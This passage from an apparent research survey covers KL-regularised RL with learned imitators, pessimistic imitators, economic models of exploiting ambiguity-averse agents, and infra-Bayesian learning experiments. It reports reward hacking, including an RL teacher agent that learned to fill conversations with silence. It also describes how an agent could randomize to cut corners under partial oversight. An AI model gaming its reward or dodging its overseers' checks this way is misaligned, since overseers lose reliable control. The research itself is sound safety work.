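Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the problem depends on how common extreme errors are. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially with size, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than the base policy. If the errors are light-tailed, relaxing the KL penalty lets the best policies become arbitrarily useful. In the example, an error with an exponential tail would be about 28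 points at odds of one in a trillion, and the chatbot would gain only 0.28. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they measured appeared to have light tails, but they warn that future rewards might not, since heavy tails are common in real-world data.

### When the base policy is a learned imitator

So far, the base policy has been one that designers trust. In practice, it is usually a model trained to imitate trusted people. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves that a KL penalty relative to such a model can allow behaviour that those people would never engage in.

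Part of the problem is that an agent can stay close to an imitator of people without staying close to the people. Suppose people never take a certain action, but an imitator trained on limited data gives it a probability of 0.1 percent. An agent that matches the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from the people.

The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that predicts people's actions by Solomonoff induction, which favours hypotheses with short programs. Every ordinary hypothesis has a variant in which people behave normally until an unprecedented event and then do whatever maximizes the agent's proxy reward. As with a doom model, no evidence from before the event can count against this variant. The agent can wait for the event and then act as the variant predicts.

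The KL divergence this switch adds depends on how many extra bits the twin's program needs. If it needs 100, the switch adds about 70 nats in total, however long the agent runs. A total limit of 10 nats would still let the agent switch with a probability of about 15 percent. Hypotheses that past evidence couldn't refute make almost anything look like something a person might do in a new situation, whereas in the proofs about agents that defer to mentors, they made novelty look dangerous.

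More training data barely helps, because it can't refute the twins and simple unprecedented events keep happening. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They also consider limiting total variation distance, another measure of how far two policies differ. This is worse, because the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the proxy, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of trusted people.

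They looked for a similar effect in a real language model, Mixtral, which served as both the base policy and a simulated student. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when a separate model rated the student's replies as positive. Each conversation had 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

The agents learned to say nothing, and the student then often said nothing too. An empty reply earned a neutral reward of 0.5 out of 1. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also stopped leaving blank lines so that more empty replies would fit into the conversation. It used most of that budget in the first few turns, after which silence was a likely continuation under the base model.

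| Comparison | Share of pairs in which GPT-3.5 judged the first teacher better |
|---|---|
| Base model against the 10-nat agent | 84.7% |
| Base model against the 20-nat agent | 88.7% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 82.3% |

A budget of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers a student with silence in even that share of real conversations. In longer conversations the silence was at least as frequent, although the same total budget allowed less divergence per token. They therefore recommend thinking about the total budget.

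The experiment supports the idea that an agent can steer an imitator into a simple pattern and keep following it with only a small KL penalty. It doesn't test the whole theorem, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward, while the theorem's agent has to find an unprecedented event and a plan that nearly maximizes its reward. Mixtral also isn't an ideal Bayesian imitator.

### A pessimistic imitator

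Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the penalty but replacing the base policy with the pessimistic imitator that Cohen earlier developed with Hutter and Neel Nanda. The imitator keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted person, chosen by the same α rule as in the stronger harm bound for guardrails. It gives each action the lowest probability that the action has under any hypothesis in the set.

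| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the request | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Request more details | 30% | 45% | 30% |
| Delete the records | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | 20% |

The lowest probabilities add up to 80 percent, and the imitator asks the person for help the other 20 percent of the time. It therefore asks more often when the hypotheses disagree. An ordinary Bayesian imitator that gave the two hypotheses equal probability would delete the records 2.5 percent of the time, and an agent could exploit that.

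If the true hypothesis is in the set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person does. An agent's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so a budget that limits divergence from the imitator also limits divergence from the person. If the person would never delete the records, an agent with a finite budget won't either. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The guarantee depends on the true hypothesis staying in the set, which a small enough α makes very likely, as with the guardrail.

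This method uses a credal set more directly than the others, because its caution comes from disagreement between plausible models of a person. It also has familiar drawbacks. The true hypothesis must be on the list, and a small α can leave the imitator with almost no probability to assign to any action. The agent must then be able to stop and ask, and someone must be available to answer. The requests become rarer, because the sum of their cubed probabilities over time is finite. But the agent still can't do anything that a plausible model of the person rules out, which may include useful things that no person would think of.

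No one has yet built a practical version for a language model. An ensemble of imitators could stand in for the set of hypotheses. Where catastrophe is possible, though, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on an ensemble without a strong argument that its members cover all the important possibilities.

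## Models from economics: how ambiguity-averse agents can be exploited

Elga's two bets showed that an ambiguity-averse agent may miss a good bargain. In the models below, a seller, an employer or a politician gains by deliberately creating ambiguity for such an agent. The agent usually follows the maxmin rule, and its beliefs may have been precise until the other party introduced the ambiguity.

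### A vague contract

*Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) studies an employer who can see the outcome of a job but not how the employee did it. In a simplified version of one of its examples, the employee can work or take one of two shortcuts.

| Action | Cost to the employee | Equally likely outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | Medium or high |
| Shortcut A | 0 | Medium or low |
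| Shortcut B | 0 | High or low |

A clear contract has to pay 2 for a medium outcome and 2 for a high one. If it paid less than 2 for a high outcome, the employee would prefer shortcut A to working, and if it paid less than 2 for a medium outcome, she would prefer shortcut B. Working then brings her an expected payment of 2, or 1 after her costs. Each shortcut also leaves her with 1, and the model assumes that she settles ties in the employer's favour.

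Now suppose the employer says only that it will pay 2 for a medium outcome alone or 2 for a high outcome alone.

| Action | Net payoff if only medium pays | Net payoff if only high pays | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortcut B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Even chance of A or B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the employee follows the maxmin rule and doesn't think of randomizing, she works for an expected payment of 1, half of what the clear contract would have paid. A slightly higher payment would make her strictly prefer to work. As in Ellsberg's urn, the worst case depends on the option she is considering. For shortcut A, the worst case is that only high outcomes pay, and for shortcut B, it is that only medium ones do.

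Vagueness doesn't help the employer if the employee has precise beliefs. If she thinks the two payment rules are equally likely, each shortcut is worth 0.5 to her and working is worth 0. To get her to work, the employer would have to raise the payment to 4, which brings the expected payment back to 2. An employee who follows maximality could choose any of the three actions, so the employer would have to influence her default.

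The employer's expected payment for work is 1 under both rules, so the employee can't dismiss either as too expensive for the employer. But the employer must commit to a rule before seeing the outcome. Otherwise, it could always pick the rule under which it owes nothing.

Dütting and colleagues assume that the employer and employee are risk-neutral, that payments can't be negative, and that the employee knows how likely each outcome is under each action. With only two possible actions, the employer can't gain from vagueness. With n actions and no outcome that costs the employer money, the best vague contract can earn the employer up to n − 1 times as much as the best clear one. If some outcomes are losses, this ratio has no upper limit. In one example, vagueness raises the employer's profit from 1 to 10.

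The employee can also gain. In another example, a vague contract raises the employer's profit from 3 to 4 and the employee's from 0 to 0.2, because it makes a more productive action worth paying for.

An employer may need as many as n − 1 payment rules to get the full benefit of ambiguity when the employee can choose among n actions. *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and Rashti, 2025) studies contracts limited to fewer rules. With ten actions, five rules always secure at least a fifth of the full profit, but having eight rules instead of nine can cut the profit in half. The paper also proves that finding the best contract of a limited size is often NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. This difficulty gives employees little protection, because the best contract without a size limit is easy to compute.

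A better protection is to accept only contracts from an "ambiguity-proof" class, meaning one in which vagueness never lets the employer get an action more cheaply. Dütting and colleagues prove that a class is ambiguity-proof exactly when, for any two contracts in it, one pays at least as much as the other for every outcome. Contracts that pay a fixed share of revenue qualify. An employee who knows only that her share will be 10 or 20 percent assumes 10 percent whatever she does, so the employer gains nothing over offering 10 percent openly. Contracts that combine a base salary with a share of revenue do not qualify, because one may pay more for poor results and another more for good ones.

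### A seller with two price lists

A seller can use the same technique to find out how much a buyer is willing to pay. Di Tillio, Kos and Messner (2017), in *The design of ambiguous mechanisms*, show that a seller can make more money from an ambiguity-averse buyer by hiding some of the rules of the sale. (A mechanism is a set of rules that turns what people report into an outcome, such as an auction.)

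In an example from the 2012 working paper by Di Tillio and colleagues, the buyer values an object at 1, 2 or 4, with probabilities of 25, 25 and 50 percent. The best mechanism without ambiguity is a fixed price of 4, which earns the seller 2 on average. The seller can instead deposit one of two price lists with a third party and tell the buyer what both lists contain but not which one applies.

| Value the buyer reports | List 1 | List 2 |
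|---|---|---|
| 1 | No sale | Sale at 1 |
| 2 | Sale at 1 | No sale |
| 4 | Sale at 4 | Sale at 4 |

Each list earns the seller 2.25 on average if the buyer is honest. A buyer who values the object at 4 gains nothing by saying so. If he pretends to value it at 2, he might get it for 1 or get nothing, so in the worst case he does no better than if he were honest. With the two lists, the seller can therefore charge the buyers who value the object most the full price and still sometimes sell to the others.

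With more possible values, the seller can take a larger share of the gains from trade. In the limit, where the buyer's value can fall anywhere in an interval, the seller takes all of the gains. Di Tillio and colleagues suggest that auctions with secret reserve prices may work this way, although they acknowledge that economists can also explain such auctions without ambiguity aversion.

### Randomizing as a hedge

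The employee can defend herself by tossing a fair coin to choose between the shortcuts, as the last row of her payoff table shows. She then has a one in four chance of a medium outcome and a one in four chance of a high one. Her expected payment is 0.5 whichever rule applies, which is more than the 0 she would get by working.

To make her work, the employer has to offer more. If the payment is x, working is worth x/2 − 1 and the coin toss is worth x/4, so x must be at least 4. The expected payment for work is then 2, the same as under the clear contract, so the employer gains nothing by being vague.

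Dütting and colleagues prove this in general. If the employee can randomize, an action that is best for her under a vague contract is also best under some clear contract that pays both sides the same as the vague one. In the example, the clear contract is the average of "4 for medium alone" and "4 for high alone", which is "2 for medium and 2 for high". The economist Howard Raiffa made a related point about Ellsberg's urn in 1961.

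The buyer can use the same defence. If he values the object at 4 and tosses a coin to decide whether to report 1 or 2, he has an even chance of getting it under either list and pays 0.5 on average. His expected gain is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, compared with 0 if he reports honestly.

But the coin helps the buyer only if he has to follow the result. Di Tillio and colleagues point out that rolling a die in one's head achieves nothing, because the buyer can still decide whether to follow it. Once the coin has landed on the side for reporting 2, he again faces the possibility of getting nothing, and he is no longer better off than if he were honest. The seller can therefore prevent the hedge by requiring buyers to report in person and not through a randomizing device. Economists still disagree about whether a mental coin toss removes ambiguity.

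### Messages that create ambiguity

Agents often receive new information before they act, which gives others another opportunity to exploit them. Suppose a voter must choose between the status quo, which is worth 1 to her, and a new policy, which is worth 3 if it works and 0 if it fails. Success and failure are equally likely, so the new policy is worth 1.5 on average and she prefers it. A politician wants her to keep the status quo and can run a trial of the policy, but must announce beforehand how its results will be reported.

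This setting comes from an example in *Ambiguous Persuasion under Dynamic Consistency* (Cheng, 2020), with payoffs chosen to fit. An honest but selective trial can persuade the voter to keep the status quo three quarters of the time. It reports "failure" whenever the new policy would fail and half the time when it would work. After such a report, the chance of failure is two thirds and the new policy is worth exactly 1, so she is willing to keep the status quo.

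The politician can do better with a trial that reveals in code whether the new policy will work. A red or a blue light comes on, and one colour means success, but nobody knows which. If the light is red, a voter who updates on each possible code separately has a credence in success of 1 under one code and 0 under the other. The worst case for the new policy is 0, so under the maxmin rule she keeps the status quo. The same happens if the light is blue, so the politician always wins. Dorian Beauchêne, Jian Li and Ming Li published a theory in 2019 that predicts this result.

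The light gives the voter no useful information, yet seeing it moves her from a precise credence of 0.5 to complete ignorance. Statisticians and philosophers call this dilation. A voter who thinks the two codes are equally likely still has a credence of 0.5 after seeing the light, and she chooses the new policy.

Bose and Renou (2014), in *Mechanism Design With Ambiguous Communication Devices*, had earlier used coded messages to influence what people report. In an example from Bose and Renou's 2011 working paper, an organizer wants two participants to report their private types honestly. A participant of the first type faces these payoffs:

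| Report | Other participant is the first type (probability 2/3) | Other participant is the second type (probability 1/3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| False | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The participant would normally lie. But suppose the organizer first sends a message about the other participant's type in a code the participant doesn't know. The beliefs the participant considers possible then include certainty in each type. Honesty now has a worst-case payoff of 1, compared with 0 for lying, so the participant tells the truth. Tossing a coin to decide whether to lie doesn't help, because its worst-case payoff is only 0.5.

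The 2014 paper shows exactly which outcomes an organizer can bring about in this way, including some that no clear procedure could achieve. The results show that honest behaviour is an equilibrium, meaning that no participant wants to deviate from it, but they don't rule out other equilibria.

Even where a coin toss would help the participant, the organizer can sometimes cancel its effect. In the supplement to Bose and Renou's paper, honest and false reports both have a worst case of 0, and a coin toss between them would guarantee 0.5. The organizer responds to a false report by asking again. Confessing now gives 0 for certain, while persisting could also give 0, so the participant is willing to confess. If he expects to confess, he gains nothing when the toss leads him to lie, so it no longer guarantees 0.5. Bose and Renou leave open whether an organizer can always do this.

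### Keeping to a plan

The coded messages work because the agent changes its plans. Before the light comes on, the voter prefers to choose the new policy whatever the colour, because that is worth 1.5 under both codes and the status quo is worth 1. Once she sees the light, she keeps the status quo instead. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. Ordinary Bayesian agents that maximize expected value don't have this problem, because the action they prefer after each message is the one they would have planned.

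For someone designing a safe agent, this is worse than a lost bargain because it weakens the guarantee that makes the maxmin rule attractive. The voter had a plan with a guaranteed average of 1.5, but she applied the rule again after the message and ended up with 1. An agent that follows the maxmin rule at every step can therefore end up with less than it could have guaranteed at the start.

Cheng proves that the politician gains nothing from ambiguity if the voter keeps to the plan that was best beforehand and both follow the maxmin rule. The proof resembles the one for randomized shortcuts. A plan that is best against the worst of a suitable set of trials is also best against some single trial in the set, so the politician could have announced that trial openly and done at least as well. The voter is still open to ordinary persuasion, and the selective trial would persuade her three quarters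 of the time, just as it would a voter with precise beliefs.

Not every way of making an agent consistent protects it from exploitation. One method that can fail is to enlarge the agent's original credal set until its plans match what it will want to do later. In the voting example, this makes the voter prefer the status quo from the beginning, so she no longer changes her mind, but the politician still gets the outcome he wants.

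Another option is to choose which distributions to update so that the original plan remains the best one. In their example, Bose and Renou say the participant would have to update using the first code after one message and the second code after the other. He would then become certain that the other participant is of the first type, whichever message arrived. This would protect his plan, but his stated beliefs would poorly reflect his evidence. Elga raised a similar objection to letting an agent's choices change its beliefs.

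A simpler approach is to let the agent's beliefs change and have it carry out the original plan anyway. Cheng's result covers this case too. Designers could build an AI agent to do this, which would also solve the problem of Elga's bets.

Even with planning, a sender who is less averse to ambiguity than the receiver may gain from sending ambiguous messages. Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication*. They find that the sender never gains from ambiguity when the receiver has only two actions, as in the voting example, but sometimes gains when the receiver has three or more.

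In the main example, a regulator designs stress tests for banks, and an investor then chooses between two productive investments and a speculative one. The regulator never wants the investor to speculate, but the investor would do so if sure enough that the banks were in bad health. A test that reveals everything would give both sides 1.5 on average if the investor followed the regulator's recommendations, and an uninformative test would give both 0.5. With known odds, the regulator can use the revealing test at most three quarters of the time without leading the investor to speculate, so both get 1.25.

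If the odds are ambiguous, an ambiguity-averse investor acts as if the uninformative test were more likely than the regulator thinks. The regulator can then use the revealing test more often. If the regulator puts the chance of the revealing test at 90 percent and the investor is averse enough to ambiguity, both get an average of 1.4 under the regulator's probabilities. The regulator is using ambiguity to influence the investor, but this is hard to call exploitation because the investor benefits too.

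Cheng reports an experiment by the economists Denis Shishkin and Pietro Ortoleva that used the same kind of coded message as the voting example. Most participants made choices consistent with their original plans, so people may be harder to exploit in this way than a simple maxmin agent.

### From people and firms to AI agents

These models describe people and firms, such as employees, buyers, voters and investors. Economists are still extending them, most recently in *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (2026). Applying the models to AI agents is an inference, but the mathematics depends on the decision rule and the available options, not on whether the agent is human, so an AI agent that met their assumptions would make the same choices.

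It is less clear whether a deployed agent would meet them. The employee in the contract example has no opinion about which payment rule is more likely and can't learn. An AI agent that did the job repeatedly under a fixed rule would know the rule after its first payment. To keep exploiting it, the employer would have to choose the rule again for every job, in a way the agent couldn't predict.

Precise probabilities alone don't protect an agent that doesn't use them to calculate an average. If Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent assigned equal probability to the two payment rules, and its pessimism level β were 0.5 or more, both rules would be in its plausible set. It could then accept the employer's vague offer for the same reason the employee does, unless it could randomize or its mentor stepped in.

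In the contract and price-list examples, the employee and the buyer lose a profit they could have made, but neither ends up worse off than if they had refused to deal. A maxmin agent can lose far more to a mugger's threat. Coded messages are more worrying because they can make an agent abandon a good plan for whichever option depends least on the unknown facts, which in the voting example is the status quo. Someone who wanted to stop an AI agent from acting might therefore only need to send it a message it couldn't interpret.

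Overseers could use the same techniques for good purposes. Suppose an AI agent can cut corners on either of two parts of a task, and its overseers have time to check only one. If they don't reveal which, a maxmin agent assumes they will catch it whichever corner it cuts. An agent that thinks each part is equally likely to be checked expects to get away with it half the time. But a maxmin agent can secure the same even chance if it can toss a coin to decide which corner to cut. Letting an agent randomize protects it from dishonest employers but makes it harder to supervise with limited resources.

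Designers can decide whether an agent's random choices are binding and whether it keeps to its plans. Making random choices binding is easier than making the agent follow a plan, because a program can act on the output of a random number generator without reconsidering. The voter can plan for the red and blue lights because she knows beforehand which messages may arrive and what each could mean. But an AI agent in an open-ended environment will often receive messages that no plan covers, and it then has to make a new decision despite any ambiguity the sender has put into them.

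## Simulations: agents with sets of models against agents with one prior

Economic models can show that a clever opponent could exploit a maxmin agent, but not how much the agent gains or loses under ordinary conditions. Simulations can measure this by giving the same tasks to agents with credal sets and agents with a precise prior. The simulation most directly aimed at AI safety uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020.

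### Learning when no model is true

Most guarantees for Bayesian learners, like the proofs about mentors and guardrails, assume that the true model is among the models the learner considers. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Kosoy and Appel argue that this assumption is unrealistic for an advanced AI, because the world it has to model contains the AI itself and perhaps other agents more complex than it is.

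*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) gives an example of how badly a Bayesian can do without a true model. The learner assumes it is watching tosses of a coin and that every bias is equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, it gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). But the results come in runs that double in length: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails, 16 heads and so on.

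After the 16 heads, the learner has seen 21 heads in 31 tosses, so it gives heads a probability of 22/33, or two thirds. The next 32 tosses are all tails, and the learner favours heads for the first 11. By the end of the run it gives tails a probability of about two thirds, just before a run of 64 heads. More data doesn't solve the problem, because each run is longer than all the earlier ones combined. A wrong model class isn't always this harmful. If heads and tails alternated on every toss, the same learner would settle on one half.

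A reader of Gelb's essay objected that a learner that can't compute the true hypothesis in general can sometimes still identify it, by finding one easy test case on which the rival hypotheses disagree. The reply was that such cases are rare, and that any class of models people could specify and a machine could learn is unlikely to include an exact description of the universe.

An opponent can also exploit the missing model. In another of Gelb's examples, a predictor called Omega asks a bettor one of two yes-or-no questions. For each question, yes and no are equally likely to be correct. A right answer wins $1.10, a wrong one loses $1, and the bettor may refuse. Omega knows the correct answers and can predict what the bettor would say.

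Suppose a Bayesian assumes that his own answers don't influence which question he gets. He then always sees one answer as at least 50 percent likely to be right, so he expects to gain at least 5 cents and accepts. But he is right about both questions only a quarter of the time. Otherwise Omega asks him one that he gets wrong, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents a round. An infra-Bayesian bettor has a credal set that includes every way Omega might pick the question. Any answers she plans to give do badly under one of them, so she refuses. If Omega actually picks at random, refusing costs her 5 cents a round. Either bettor could win an average of 5 cents a round by answering at random, as long as Omega couldn't predict the choice.

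### Scaled and offset distributions

A hypothesis in infra-Bayesianism is a set of distributions. It can describe one regularity, such as "every second signal is a zero", and leave everything else open. The agent can assign prior probabilities to several hypotheses and average over them, but within each hypothesis it assumes the worst distribution in the set.

Updating every distribution separately can make a maxmin agent abandon a good plan, as the voter did when she saw the coded light. Kosoy and Appel prevent this by attaching two numbers to each distribution. The scale is the probability that the distribution gave to what the agent has seen so far. The offset is the reward the agent would have expected from the branches that its observations have ruled out. The value of an option under that distribution is

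scale × expected reward + offset.

At the start, the scale is 1 and the offset is 0.

An example from the *Introduction* shows how the update works. The agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". In the Copy environment, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the Reverse Heads environment, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent assigns no probabilities to the two environments.

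If the coin lands tails, the agent should say "tails", which helps in Copy and costs nothing in Reverse Heads. What it should say after heads is less obvious. Before the toss, its two remaining plans have these values:

| What the agent plans to say after heads | Copy | Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The better plan is to say "tails". Suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent updated in the usual way, it would be indifferent, because either word would be worth 1 in one environment and 0 in the other.

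With the new update, both environments have a scale of 0.5, because the chance of heads was 0.5. The offset is 0.5 in Copy, where tails would have given a reward of 1, and 0.25 in Reverse Heads, where it would have given 0.5. Saying "tails" is now worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in Copy and 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 in Reverse Heads. These values are the same as before the toss, so the agent keeps to its plan. A final step rescales the values to run from 0 to 1 again, which doesn't affect their ranking.

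To be consistent in this way, the agent must keep track of what it would have done in situations that never arose. Its choice also depends on rewards it can no longer get, the kind of behaviour that puzzled Elga.

### What the regret bounds promise

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) prove limits on how much an agent loses while it learns. Each of the agent's models assigns a set of distributions to every action. Before each outcome, nature may pick any distribution in the set, taking the agent's past behaviour into account. A model is true if nature always picks from its sets, so several models can be true at once.

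For each model that could be true, Appel and Kosoy compare the agent's total reward with the most that an agent who knew the model could guarantee. In the two settings they work out in detail, the shortfall after T decisions grows roughly as the square root of T, so the average shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero.

Suppose the agent with the two levers considers two models. One gives the original intervals, which guarantee it 0.4 a pull. The other adds that the first lever always pays at least 60 percent of the time. If both are true, the agent must eventually average about 0.6. The maxmin agent with only the original intervals would stay with the second lever forever.

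The guarantee is only as strong as the best true model in the class, so an agent whose only true model is "anything can happen" has no useful guarantee. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also computationally inefficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could do as well in one of the two settings.

A critical review, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023), calls what infra-Bayesianism can prove so far "pretty weak". One reason is that the theory has no good way to handle traps, which are mistakes with permanent consequences. If one action leads to permanent bliss and another to permanent misery, and the agent can find out which is which only by trying, no policy has low regret in both possible worlds. Ordinary learning theory has the same problem, which the theorems on pessimistic agents avoid by assuming a mentor.

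The review also raises a concern about how the agent behaves when things go better than its hypotheses guarantee. Suppose it has learned that hot stoves burn, and then has a run of good luck that it can't explain. Its worst-case planning gives this situation almost no weight, because an adversary able to withhold the luck would have done so. A policy can therefore have low regret under every hypothesis even if it makes the agent touch the stove after such luck.

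Partial hypotheses can help with this. Suppose good outcomes come at exactly the steps divisible by 4, 9, 25 or another square greater than 1, which is about 39 percent of steps. No finite-state model describes this pattern exactly. But the hypothesis "good outcomes come at every step divisible by 4 or 9" is simple and true, and it accounts for 33 of the 39 percent. The review argues that an infra-Bayesian learner with this hypothesis can't go badly wrong on the sequence, whereas an ordinary learner limited to finite-state models can.

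### The trap experiment

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues published the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. A credal set usually has infinitely many members, but the program stores only its corner points. This is enough because the lowest value always occurs at a corner, and the update never creates new corners.

Aryal and colleagues first checked that the agent behaved as the theory predicts. It made the same choices as an ordinary Bayesian on four simulated slot machines when its set contained only one distribution. They also tested it on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts 10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave an open box containing 1. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box is worth 10α and taking both is worth 11 − 10α, so taking one is better when α is above 55 percent. The agent chose the better policy at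 every accuracy, but it knew the payoffs and the accuracy beforehand, so it had nothing to learn.

In the trap experiment, the agent repeatedly pulls one of two arms and has to learn which one pays more often. One arm pays 1 on 70 percent of pulls and the other pays 1 on 30 percent. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000. The reported totals imply that each run had 100 pulls and that the chance of the loss was 1 percent per pull.

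All the agents start with even odds on which arm gives more reward. The Bayesian agents also have a prior probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent has no such probability and judges each arm by the worse of the two kinds of world. It then takes the arm with the highest value, as the "greedy" Bayesian agents do. Other Bayesian agents use Thompson sampling, drawing a hypothesis at random in proportion to its probability and acting as if it were true. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with an agent that knows the true world.

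| Worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% risky | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% risky | Thompson sampling, prior of 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% risky | Thompson sampling, prior of 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
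| 99% safe | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 99% safe | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 99% safe | Thompson sampling, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

In the mostly risky worlds, the greedy Bayesian with the 1 percent prior kept pulling the trapped arm. Each pull without a loss made the world seem slightly safer, so only a catastrophe could correct its belief. A 1 percent chance of catastrophe per pull gives about a 63 percent chance of at least one in 100 pulls, close to the 65 percent in the table. The infra-Bayesian agent learned which arm gave the higher reward and then avoided that arm.

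In the safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100, so its expected reward was about 30 instead of 70.

### How far the priors and worlds decide the result

The Bayesian agent would not have failed without an extremely overconfident prior. Once a greedy Bayesian knows which arm gives more reward, that arm is worth 0.7 − 10q, where q is the agent's probability that the world is risky. The safe arm is worth 0.3, so the agent chooses it whenever q is above 4 percent. A prior of 10 or 50 percent would have protected the agent about as well as the correct 99 percent. The experiment is good evidence that a badly overconfident prior is dangerous, but not that precise priors are dangerous in general.

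The same threshold determines which policy is better on average. If a share r of worlds is risky, always pulling the higher-reward arm loses an average of 960r, and always pulling the other arm loses 40(1 − r). The two losses are equal when r is 4 percent. At 1 percent, the cautious policy loses about 40 per run and the bold one about 10. A designer who is confident that risky worlds are that rare should prefer the bold policy, unless a catastrophe is worse than a loss of 1,000.

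The infra-Bayesian agent's success also depended on which worlds its designers included. If they had added a third kind, with the trap on the lower-reward arm, the worst case would have been 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 for the higher-reward arm and 0.3 − 10 = −9.7 for the other. The agent would then have chosen the higher-reward arm and, in the original risky worlds, suffered about as many catastrophes as the overconfident Bayesian. In the power-grid example, adding one model similarly reversed the maxmin choice.

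Infra-Bayesianism is meant for agents whose models are all false, but the trap experiment doesn't test that case, because every agent's hypotheses included the true world. The agents differed in how they handled the possibility of a trap. The infra-Bayesian agent was cautious because Aryal and colleagues chose not to give it a prior probability for risky worlds. If they had, it would have become an ordinary Bayesian agent.

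Withholding it also keeps the agent from learning that a world is safe, because the agent rarely pulls the arm that could provide evidence. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agents' regret bounds grow in proportion to the number of decisions. This is consistent with Appel and Kosoy's theorem, which compares an agent only with what its true models guarantee. The model "safe or risky" guarantees only 0.3 per pull, which is what the agent gets. The program is also limited to small sets of hypotheses and to tasks in which actions don't change the agent's later situation.

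### The ambiguity dilemma

Mantas Radzvilas, William Peden and Francesco De Pretis compared the two kinds of agent on a task without traps in *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians* (2024). A player watches four tosses of a coin of unknown bias and may then bet on the fifth. The price, δ, is a random number between 0 and 1. Betting on heads wins 1 − δ or loses δ, betting on tails wins δ or loses 1 − δ, and abstaining pays nothing. The player remembers all earlier tosses and plays 1,000 games with each coin, whose chance of heads is 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent.

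In *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis simulate players betting on coin flips. The precise player, Stan, starts with every bias equally likely and maximizes expected winnings. The imprecise players start with a set of priors, some strongly favouring heads and others tails, and use nine different decision rules. Stan earned significantly more on average than any of them. Some matched him on the less biased coins, but none did better.

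Stan was also less likely to be losing money overall at any given point, although advocates often defend imprecise credences as the cautious choice. He learned quickly enough to build up winnings that covered his later losses. Players that abstained avoided some bad bets but had smaller winnings to cover the bets they did lose.

The imprecise players did worse because their beliefs changed more slowly. Suppose the strongest priors in a player's set carry as much weight as s earlier tosses that all landed the same way. After h heads in n tosses, the player's credences in heads run from h/(n + s) to (h + s)/(n + s), a range of width s/(n + s). If s is 100 and the coin has landed heads 90 times in 100, the range is 0.45 to 0.95, whereas Stan's credence is 0.89. At a price of 0.6, Stan bets on heads and expects to win 0.29. A maxmin player abstains because its lowest expected payoff is −0.15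 on heads and −0.35 on tails.

The later study *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory* (Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues, 2024) gives the average number of bets. If a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, someone who knew the bias would bet on heads in about 900 of the 1,000 games.

| Player | Bets on heads | Bets on tails | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stan | 899 | 101 | 0 |
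| Maxmin | 830 | 93 | 77 |
| Minimax regret | 856 | 119 | 25 |
| "Optimist" | 869 | 131 | 0 |

The maxmin player mostly missed good bets on heads. The optimist never abstained, but it bet on tails about 30 times too often.

That study also tried an updating rule from Dempster–Shafer theory, another way of representing ignorance. This rule never gives wider ranges than the usual one and sometimes gives narrower ones. With it, the maxmin player abstained in about 76 games instead of 77. Peden and colleagues tested a different fix called Alpha Cut, which drops priors that have predicted much worse than the best one in the set. They concluded that it doesn't reliably combine a good representation of ambiguity with coherence and good performance.

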